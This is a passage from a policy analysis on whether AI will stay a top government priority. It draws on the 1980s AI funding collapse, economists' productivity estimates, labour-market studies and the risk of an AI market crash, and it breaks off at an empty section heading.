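AI funding more than doubled in two years, then barely kept up with inflation. DARPA supplied about 70 per cent of it throughout, so a change in one agency's priorities could affect most of the field.

Britain turned down an invitation to join the Japanese project and started its own, the Alvey programme. On 28 April 1983 Lord Trefgarne read the government's plans to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1983). The research would cost about £350 million over five years, of which the government would pay around £200 million and industry the rest. AI was only part of the programme, which also covered microchips, software engineering and the way people use computers. The public share would "not add to existing allocations", so departments had to find it within their budgets.

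Margaret Thatcher's government disliked subsidising industry, and the opposition teased it for changing its mind. Trefgarne answered that individual companies could not be expected to match a Japanese national effort on their own. The government was responding to what it feared Japan might achieve, but when a peer asked how much Japan was spending, Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee report that had proposed Alvey. At Edinburgh, where Lighthill's review had done the most damage, the AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15.

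### The collapse of the expert-system market

For a few years expert systems looked like a good business. The best-known, XCON, configured orders for the computer maker DEC, which said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, explains why so few companies managed to repeat this success. Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, but had to hire other scarce experts to maintain them. The rules needed updating as products changed, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work.

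In 1987, the market for specialized AI hardware collapsed as well. Several firms had been selling expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI, but customers had little reason to buy them once Sun Microsystems and others offered cheaper general-purpose workstations that were good enough.

Strategic Computing was also missing its targets, although speech recognition went well. DARPA gave up on the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. That year Jacob Schwartz replaced Amarel as head of the computing office. Schwartz considered expert systems little more than clever programming and cut their funding. DARPA's leaders turned to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction. After about 1990, a larger supercomputing initiative absorbed what was left of Strategic Computing, according to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and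 Technology of a history of the programme.

Britain's Alvey programme wound down at about the same time. It was scheduled to end in June 1988 (Keliher, *Policy-making in information technology*, 1987), and the government reduced the funding from that year. By 2018, no British programme of its kind had matched it in size, according to one of Alvey's evaluators (*To every thing there is a season*, University of Manchester, 2018).

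### What part each cause played

Several causes arrived in 1987, which makes them hard to separate. Missed promises probably mattered most in the United States, because the failures were visible to both the Pentagon and the market. Schwartz's arrival affected where the money went and how quickly it moved, but even a director with more faith in expert systems would have had a vehicle that couldn't do its job. Budget cuts under Ronald Reagan made it harder to keep disappointing projects going. No single US report was as influential as Lighthill's had been in Britain.

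Japan's role in the rise of AI funding is clearer than its role in the decline. British ministers named Japanese competition as a reason for Alvey, and Feigenbaum used it to campaign for American money. American funding levelled off in 1987, five years before Japan's Fifth Generation project ended with mixed reviews, so the project's end can't have started the decline, though it probably helped to prolong it. Supporters of AI lost their best argument for restoring the money when Japan's computers turned out not to threaten American industry and Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s. This is close to the case in Richardson's model where rivalry amplifies a government's other reasons for caring about AI but can't replace them.

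Governments kept using AI during the second winter, though some funding fell. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic research on AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, but an applied programme called Intelligent Systems and Software, only part of which was AI, received about $60 million in 1995. The American military used an AI system called DART to schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1990–91. A former head of DARPA reckoned that DART alone had justified the agency's whole investment in AI. Yale's Drew McDermott had predicted in 1984 that if the boom collapsed, researchers would hurriedly rename their projects, and many did work under other labels. South Korea's funding for AI rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the decline wasn't worldwide.

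### Which causes could still operate

According to Haigh, early AI depended on governments because it was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers and had no products to sell. AI still needs expensive computers, but companies now buy most of them, and their AI products are widely used. In the United States, private investment in AI now far exceeds federal spending.

This changes what a government can achieve by cutting AI funding. In 1973 a research council could shrink British robotics by refusing grants, and ministers had nothing further to deal with. If Washington cancelled every AI grant tomorrow, companies would still build data centres and release models that can break into computer systems, and the government would have to respond. Repeating the old cuts would therefore hurt universities far more than it would lower AI's rank among government priorities. The industry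 now depends on investors, so a financial crash could do some of the damage that DARPA's cuts once did.

Of the causes of the earlier cuts, a change of official applies most easily to the next ten years. Heilmeier and Schwartz redirected research without a new law, and a president who takes office in January 2029 could redirect the attention of the whole White House in the same way. Successors often want their own projects, and they have less to lose by admitting that a predecessor's favourite project has disappointed.

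A critical report could also matter, though probably not one like Lighthill's, because few officials would now believe that AI doesn't work. A modern version of ALPAC's argument is easier to imagine. A commission could find that AI is useful, that existing agencies can manage its risks, and that no emergency requires the president's time. Judging by the 1960s and 1970s, such a report would have the most effect if the people who commissioned it already wanted to reduce their commitment to AI.

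General budget cuts still threaten university research and new defence programmes. They matter less for export controls, permits and model testing, which cost little. Cuts might even make these tools more attractive to a president who wants to influence AI cheaply.

Concern about a rival could fade again, but less easily with China than it did with Japan. Japan was an American ally and its challenge was commercial, so one disappointing project and a recession were enough to ease American worries. The Pentagon also sees China as a military opponent, and would probably keep worrying about Chinese AI after a failed programme or a few bad years for China's economy.

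AI could also fail to meet expectations again. XCON saved the manufacturer DEC $40 million a year, but expert systems still declined because too few other companies could get the same result. Political leaders now expect AI to raise growth across whole economies, which is much harder than saving one company money.

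## Whether a weak economic effect would lower AI's rank

Many governments promote AI because they expect it to bring economic growth, so they might lose interest if the growth didn't come. For that to happen, AI's effect on output must be small or slow, and officials must notice and give AI less priority in response. Economists have made a serious case that the effect will be small or slow, but whether officials would notice and lose interest has received much less scrutiny.

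### Acemoglu's low estimate

The classic low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu divides the economy's work into tasks and applies a version of Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, a saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by roughly that part's share of output times the saving. If bakeries account for 1 per cent of output and cut their costs by 10 per cent, the economy gains about 0.1 per cent. For AI, this becomes:

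gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of a technology's effect on the whole economy.

Acemoglu took the inputs from other people's research. A 2023 rating of which tasks language models could help with implied that those tasks make up 19.9 per cent of output. A study of computer vision suggested that companies could profitably automate 23 per cent of those, which leaves 4.6 per cent of output. Two experiments, one with professional writers and one with customer-service staff, pointed to an average saving of 27 per cent on labour. Labour is a little over half the cost of a task, so the total cost saving is 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years.

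Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.66 per cent over the decade. That is less than 0.07 per cent a year, in an economy where productivity has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* He expects GDP to rise somewhat more, by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade, because companies would also invest more. But he thinks even 0.66 per cent may be too high, since the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy for it to learn.

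Changing the inputs shows which of them determines the result. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so the larger figures in the table are rough.

| Assumption | Share of output affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Savings double | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Companies automate every exposed task | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
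| Both of these | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 0.56% |
| AI affects half of all output and savings double | 50% | 28.8% | 14.4% | 1.35% |

Larger savings on the affected tasks would not be enough to make the gain large. Even if AI did those tasks at no cost, the gain could not exceed 4.6 per cent over ten years, because the other 95.4 per cent of output would cost as much as before. At Acemoglu's rate of saving, AI would have to affect about 73 per cent of output to add a percentage point a year. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much of the economy's work AI takes on, and the two figures behind that share are the most outdated. The 2023 rating predates models that can work for hours on their own. The 23 per cent comes from vision systems that a company often had to develop for its own use, whereas anybody can subscribe to a language model.

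*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different objection, that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels, especially research. It argues that productivity growth could double if more scientific fields came to rely on computing. Research is certainly speeding up. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and AI tools that help to build better AI. But a proof doesn't raise output, and a new drug usually spends years in trials. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect more from AI by 2050, but a weaker reason to expect much more by 2036.

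### Why large gains may come late

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan presented in a talk for a World Bank conference, splits the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters try the product, for instance by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt to it. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. The later stages depend on how fast companies can make products reliable, retrain staff, change contracts and satisfy regulators.

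The electric motor is the standard example of a technology whose economic gains came late. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology in the sense that electricity was one, so they don't expect its effects to be trivial.

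A company's measured productivity can fall while it reorganises, then rise later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart. Suppose 100 people at a company produce goods worth 100. The company moves 5 of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output drops to 95. Statisticians record a 5 per cent fall in productivity, because they count the redesigners' hours but mostly not the value of what they are building. Later the same 100 people produce goods worth 110. Measured productivity jumps by 16 per cent, which is too high because part of the rise is a return on the redesign work, whose value statisticians mostly left out.

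Some companies may be in the dip now. Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, described three groups of companies in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but haven't benefited yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most haven't used it on any significant scale. Perhaps 10 per cent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Furman thinks the others will follow, and that companies would still have a lot to gain even if the models stopped improving today.

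The J-curve can explain away almost any disappointing figure, because nobody has specified how long the dip should last for AI. Weak statistics in 2030 would be consistent with both a late boom and no boom at all.

### Productivity in 2026

American labour productivity, or output per hour, grew by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so the recent growth looks more like a return to normal than a boom.

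It's also hard to credit AI with much of the recent gain in productivity. Output per hour rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker or use their existing equipment more heavily, and Federal Reserve research attributes much of the gain to these causes, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, think the gain comes mainly from factors that predate generative AI. They say AI's effect on productivity has been small so far, but they expect it to become large and lasting.

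Total factor productivity looks worse. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 in July that it did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025 and that it had fallen in 2026. Output per hour then grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. One quarter is too little to overturn the calculation for 2026, but that calculation covered only part of the year.

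In the same article Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. That would already be three-quarters of what Acemoglu expected in ten years, though the comparison is loose because Furman's figure is for labour productivity and Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity. Furman forecasts that growth in labour productivity will rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

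Since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which includes software, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). We would expect this if AI helps programmers most. However, AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, so some of the growth probably comes from selling AI rather than using it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but they have an obvious reason to make their AI spending sound worthwhile.

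### What AI can do and how much companies use it

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether AI can do paid work. AI agents are given real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3 per cent in November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

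A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is strong evidence that Acemoglu's 2023 inputs are out of date, but much weaker evidence about output in 2027. Somebody still has to check every project when an agent fails on 59 per cent of them, and checking an architect's drawings may take nearly as long as producing them. The index also covers only jobs that a freelancer can do remotely from a written brief, whereas most office work involves colleagues, unwritten rules and responsibility for the results.

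The result also matters to the argument that AI will spread slowly. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has admitted that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his view. Agents have come much closer to that than most people expected, but buyers would not usually say that an agent with a 41 per cent pass rate works out of the box.

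Companies use only a small part of this ability. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing quickly but that most firms don't use AI very intensively, or at all. Workers seem to be ahead of their employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46 per cent of American adults who responded were using language models at work by the middle of 2025. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot saves some time, but the company gains little until it reorganises the work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

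### Jobs

In late 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). It has 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers had stopped hiring rather than laid people off.

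The gap is real, but AI's part in it is uncertain. The gap depends on a trend line that would have been different if the researchers had chosen other years. The decline also started only five months after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any company could have reorganised around it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. Their finding on job advertisements is more telling. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the broader economy.

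Studies that compare groups of workers can rule out more alternative explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The researchers controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a struggling company that cut everyone would not produce this result. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assists with it, and it remained when they excluded technology companies. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern among new graduates. In the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because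 graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. In the occupations that use Claude most, real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found almost the reverse, that employers adjusted mainly through jobs, not pay. The studies may disagree partly because a fall in employment among workers in their early twenties can disappear in the total for an occupation. But if two careful studies disagree on both pay and employment, the effect is probably still modest for workers as a whole. Carollo and colleagues also call it small and mixed.

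By late 2026, AI had probably made it harder for some young people to start a career and added a little to productivity. This supports the view that the economic effect is slow, but not Acemoglu's view that it will still be tiny in 2034.

### Whether officials would notice

Nobody could see an effect as small as the one Acemoglu estimates in the official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that productivity grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised the figure to 2.4 per cent. That revision was more than four times the yearly gain in Acemoglu's estimate. The bureau also raised the annual rate for the quarter itself from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent.

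If AI's economic effect is weak, officials could notice only that a promised boom had not arrived, and whether they notice even that depends on the rest of the economy. If productivity keeps growing at 2.4 per cent for other reasons, a president can credit AI, and few voters will check the claim against total factor productivity. If there is a recession, people may blame AI for poor economic figures that it had little to do with.

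Central bankers are watching AI's economic effect closely because they have to judge whether growth will cause inflation. In November 2026, Jefferson (2026) discussed the puzzles of measuring productivity in *Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on new technology, old questions*, and Mary Daly, head of the San Francisco Fed, gave the keynote at a Stanford forum on economic policy in the age of AI. According to 冯, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, sees AI as a source of growth. Mihov thinks cutting interest rates in the hope of an AI miracle is too optimistic. If the Fed did so and the growth didn't come, inflation would make the mistake obvious.

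Voters may also notice AI's costs more easily than its benefits, because they can see that they are paying more for a laptop without looking at productivity data. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had raised the prices of memory chips and some other goods enough to increase headline inflation. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concludes that AI could eventually lower prices but that there is no evidence of this yet.

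However, ministers who promised growth and executives who sell AI have more influence on a president's agenda than central bankers do, because the president's advisers mostly hear about AI from them. Both groups can cite the J-curve, the pattern in which a new technology raises productivity only after a delay. If the figures disappoint in 2030, an official who wants to continue can fairly reply that electricity took longer to show results. The government would probably remain patient until its leader changed.

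### Computers and the productivity paradox

Governments have waited a long time for a technology to raise productivity before. American productivity growth fell from nearly 3 per cent a year in the decades after the Second World War to about half that after 1973, while companies were filling their offices with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The gains appeared in the mid-1990s, when growth returned to near its postwar rate for about a decade.

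The US government became more interested in computing in the years before computers' effect showed up in productivity statistics. In 1987, the year of Solow's remark, Ronald Reagan put tariffs on Japanese electronics in a dispute over chips, and Congress agreed to pay about half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. In 1991 George H. W. Bush signed a law to expand research on high-performance computing and networks. DARPA did cut its AI work in these years, but it did so because products had failed, not because of national statistics. Fear of Japan and the needs of the armed forces affected the government's interest in computing far more than growth figures did.

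Computers did not remain a presidential priority even after they produced economic gains, so strong growth would not guarantee that AI kept its rank.

The comparison with computing is imperfect because computing was never a top-tier priority for long, and leaders in the 1980s hadn't told voters that it would transform the economy. Trump and several other leaders have made AI central to their economic plans, so they or their successors have more to lose politically if AI's economic effect is weak.

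### What would keep AI on the agenda without growth

AI can eliminate jobs without raising growth much. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace people but not much better at the work. Suppose a clerk processes an insurance claim for $10 and an AI agent does it for $9.50. The insurer saves 5 per cent, while the clerk loses the whole wage. If AI had this effect in many occupations, Acemoglu's low estimate could be right and politicians would still face many angry people. Workers' share of American output had already fallen to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI is probably not the main reason, but politicians can easily cite the figure in speeches.

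People with political experience, among them Raimondo's group and Gene Sperling, are already organising around the subject. Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, has called for using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. A weak economy would reduce that revenue and increase demand for it. Such a dispute would keep AI high on the agenda but shift policy from promoting AI towards taxing or restricting it.

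It could also turn AI into a jobs issue. Sperling's plan is mainly about full employment, and a labour department could run most of it without the White House having to examine how AI models work. Whether AI remained a separate priority would depend on whether people kept blaming it for the missing jobs, rather than interest rates or a particular company. Slow hiring makes AI harder to blame, as Leicht warned, because graduates who never get an interview can't tell why.

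Poor growth figures would barely weaken the security reasons for prioritizing AI. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous whether or not it raises productivity. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay written in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first, but still concludes that it is critical for the United States to keep control of the technology's direction. Someone who holds that view would have no reason to care less about AI after a decade of weak productivity growth.

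This protection is stronger in the United States and China than elsewhere. Canada gave AI its own minister largely for economic reasons, and many smaller countries' national strategies are plans for growth from technology that foreign companies will supply. If that growth didn't come, those governments would have fewer other reasons to keep a head of government involved, and a finance minister looking for savings would find it easier to close an AI ministry than an army's computing programme. A weak economic effect would therefore probably lower AI's rank first in countries that don't build the leading models, and in the United States only if fears about security and jobs had also faded.

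## Whether a market crash or slower technical progress would lower AI's rank

A market crash and slower technical progress are separate risks. Share prices can collapse while the technology is still improving, and if developers ran out of ways to improve AI, companies could still earn money from their existing models. Investors can lose confidence in AI within a week, whereas weak growth would take years to show in the statistics. Because a crash is sudden and public, a government has to respond to it, but slower progress gives officials fewer reasons to act.

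### Eden and Grunewald on a new AI winter

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that another AI winter was coming. Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, wrote a detailed reply, and both made claims specific enough to check.

Eden thought AI systems were too unreliable to be worth much. Raising accuracy from 99 per cent to 99.99 per cent is far harder than reaching 99, as makers of self-driving cars had been finding for a decade, and Eden didn't think most of the economy's value lay in work that tolerates errors. He also expected hardware to hold AI back, because chips were improving more slowly than before, the world would probably get at most 100 times more computing power, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. He expected low profits too, because AI suited cheap, unimportant work and a ChatGPT query cost three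 to five times as much as a Google search.

Grunewald replied that AI looks unreliable because people pay most attention to the hardest things it can do. Two years earlier, GPT-3 had correctly sorted lists of ten single-digit numbers in at most 2 of 50 attempts, while ChatGPT did it in 5 out of 5. Self-driving cars are harder because they have to do every part of driving well and a mistake can kill someone. Grunewald thought chips could improve in ways other than shrinking transistors, and that companies would spend more and find more efficient methods. ChatGPT had reportedly reached 100 million monthly users in two months, and Grunewald expected systems like it to be profitable within two years.

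Grunewald estimated a 5 per cent chance of an AI winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least 50 per cent in yearly global investment in AI. Grunewald thought the most likely causes would be larger models no longer performing much better than smaller ones, AI continuing to fail on unfamiliar problems, and developers running out of good data.

### How the arguments have held up

Reliability remains a problem, as Eden predicted, and the best agents still fail on most freelance projects. He was wrong that this would keep the market small, since Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Programmers, who are among the heaviest users of AI, can probably tolerate errors because they can test code before relying on it.

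Hardware mattered less than either of them expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Eden had acknowledged that a major change of method might sustain progress, and training models to reason at length before they answer probably counts as one.

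Eden has been closer to right about profits so far. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but lost $567 million in the third, about 3 per cent of its revenue.

Grunewald's 5 per cent now looks low, mainly because investment has grown so fast that halving it would no longer be extraordinary. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that the biggest technology companies spent roughly $800 billion on data centres in 2026. Matthew Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* puts their 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at $410 billion. The two figures may not cover quite the same things, but a 50 per cent fall would only return spending to about its level a year earlier.

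A fall of that size could also leave governments' priorities unchanged. By Grunewald's own figures, corporate investment in AI dropped by 49 per cent between 2014 and 2015. Few people remember this as an AI winter, and governments began to publish national AI strategies in 2016.

### How much money is at risk

Anthropic has paying customers, but it has committed to spending far more than they now pay it. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, although quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144 to 47 per cent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company's net loss was $23.3 billion, though most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares.

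Anthropic's commitments are a bigger worry than its loss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments on top of the headline figure. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need more than thirteen years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion alone. It can pay if revenue keeps growing quickly, but if growth stalls, the companies that built data centres for it could be in financial trouble too.

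Investors were still willing to take that risk in November. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December were about 45 per cent above it. These swings suggest that investors have little idea what the company will eventually earn.

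A crash could also hurt the rest of the economy. The economist Dean Baker (2026) estimates in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that AI companies make up well over $25 trillion of a stock market worth about $80 trillion. Madhani and Rugaber report that rising AI shares have boosted consumer spending, mostly by enriching the wealthiest tenth of families, who own about 85 per cent of stock wealth. A crash would therefore reduce consumer spending as well as construction. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that people in the White House were among those asking what a bust would do.

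China's STAR50 index of AI and chip companies fell by 40 per cent in less than four months, wiping out about $480 billion, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). There was no obvious trigger, and Baker notes that Chinese AI was gaining a larger share of the world market at the time. Xi still discussed AI with Trump in Shenzhen in November, but a few weeks is too short to judge a lasting effect, and the losses were less than 2 per cent of what American AI companies are worth. The crash could increase the state's role, because Beijing had hoped that private savers would pay for much of the AI boom.

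### Leicht's account of a bursting bubble

Leicht's *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, explains how a crash could damage AI policy even if AI kept improving. People can invest in specific businesses, such as chipmakers, data centres and software companies, but not in the general idea that AI will be important. Many of these investments pay off only in one particular future.

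Investors have funded AI projects that depend on incompatible futures. Some depend on a few countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, running AI models for everyone else, and others depend on each country needing its own data centres. Similarly, if the companies that build models capture most of the revenue, the companies that sell products built on those models will suffer. Once it becomes clear which future is coming, investors will sell whatever depended on the other one.

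The second step in Leicht's account is political, because AI companies rely on governments for permits, energy, favourable copyright rules and large contracts. If politicians begin to think AI has disappointed, they may stop promoting it, which gives investors another reason to sell. Falling prices then make AI look even more disappointing. Leicht adds that AI already looks like a bubble, so nervous investors may sell early.

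Leicht expects the leading developers to survive, partly because they have already secured most of the money for the next few years' computing power. The harm would be to policy. Experts who warned that AI would advance faster than expected would lose credibility. Policies that promote AI would also lose credibility, since environmentalists, unions and copyright holders could argue that the government had been chasing a fantasy. Safety policies that rest on predictions of very powerful AI would be harder to defend. Populists on the left and right would find it easier to dismiss expert advice and campaign against the industry.

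Most of these effects would change the direction of AI policy more than AI's rank. The loss of credibility threatens its rank more, because leaders may stop listening to people they think misled them. Leicht advises such people to say little after a crash and return when interest picks up. That may protect their reputations, but Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs are useful only if they are present when a policy window opens.

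Leicht heard from policymakers who wondered whether GPT-5 was a flop, but AI's rank rose over the following year, so one disappointing release did no lasting damage. Officials also depend less on outside predictions now. The Commerce Department reviews advanced models itself, and AI models have broken into real companies' systems. A fall in share prices would not discredit that evidence.

### Trump and the fall in Nvidia's shares

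President Trump became more involved in the AI industry when AI shares fell in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November over a personal scandal that also raised security concerns. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, then lost all its gains for the year. Vance, Bessent and Lutnick lobbied the board, and Trump phoned into its meeting on 22 November to argue for Huang's return. The board reinstated Huang the next day, and the S&P 500, a broader index, rose by 4.7 per cent.

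*Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that allies had told Trump that Huang was too important to the economy to lose. Three House committees scheduled interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked which officials had advised the board on security. By early December, senior officials were reportedly considering a government stake in Nvidia (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"*).

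This is good evidence that a crash would get a president's attention, at least while Trump is in office. But Trump intervenes in companies more than most presidents do. His government has also taken stakes in Intel and US Steel, and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026) treats the episode as part of the same habit. And the shares fell because of a scandal, so Trump could hope to fix the problem by bringing one man back. A board vote could not fix the problem if customers stopped paying for AI.

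### What happened after the dot-com bust and 2008

Governments have responded very differently to past crashes. When the internet bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq lost almost 80 per cent of its value, by Baker's figures. The crash then spread to telecommunications companies that had built too many cables for internet traffic. MacCarthy (2025) reports in *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* that half a million people lost their jobs and 23 companies went bankrupt.

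The federal government did not rescue the industry after the dot-com crash. The main federal law that followed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, tightened rules on company accounts. George W. Bush signed it nine days after the telecoms company WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. The law dealt with fraud, and Congress would have had much the same reason to pass it if WorldCom had been in a different industry. The internet kept spreading, and regulators and courts handled most disputes about it.

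The banking crisis of 2008 took up far more of leaders' time. That October, Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system, and later set up a commission to investigate the causes. Barack Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act, a huge law on financial regulation, in July 2010. Finance was clearly a top-tier priority for about two years. Specialist agencies then spent much of the decade writing the detailed rules, and in 2018 Congress relaxed some of them for smaller banks.

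Borrowing explains much of the difference between the dot-com crash and the 2008 crash. Shareholders bore most of the dot-com losses, but in 2008 the losses threatened banks that everyone else depended on. If AI companies paid for their data centres entirely out of profits, a crash would probably look more like 2000. Scherer warns that they increasingly use debt, much of it from private lenders whom regulators barely supervise, and that many of the loans fall due within a few years. The share of data-centre spending funded by loans is therefore a useful sign of how a government would react to a crash.

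Campaigners are already preparing to oppose a bailout of the AI industry if the market crashes. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority after a crash, but only if they refuse to bail out the industry. Baker also opposes a bailout. Even if the government refused one, AI would remain in the headlines because the president would have to explain the decision.

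But that attention might go to debt and unemployment, with the Treasury in charge. MacCarthy's proposals would spread the work across more of the government. Regulators would stop utilities from charging households for power plants that data centres no longer needed, public bodies would buy up unused energy infrastructure, and agencies would support AI in hospitals and schools. MacCarthy was wrong in 2025 that models were "probably about as good as they are going to get", but his advice on a crash doesn't depend on that claim. A government that followed his advice would be active on AI without the president having to do much.

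A crash would probably raise AI's rank at first. Judging by the 2008 financial crisis, the effect might last about two years, so a crash in 2028 would do little by itself to keep AI in the top tier in 2036.

### What could slow AI down

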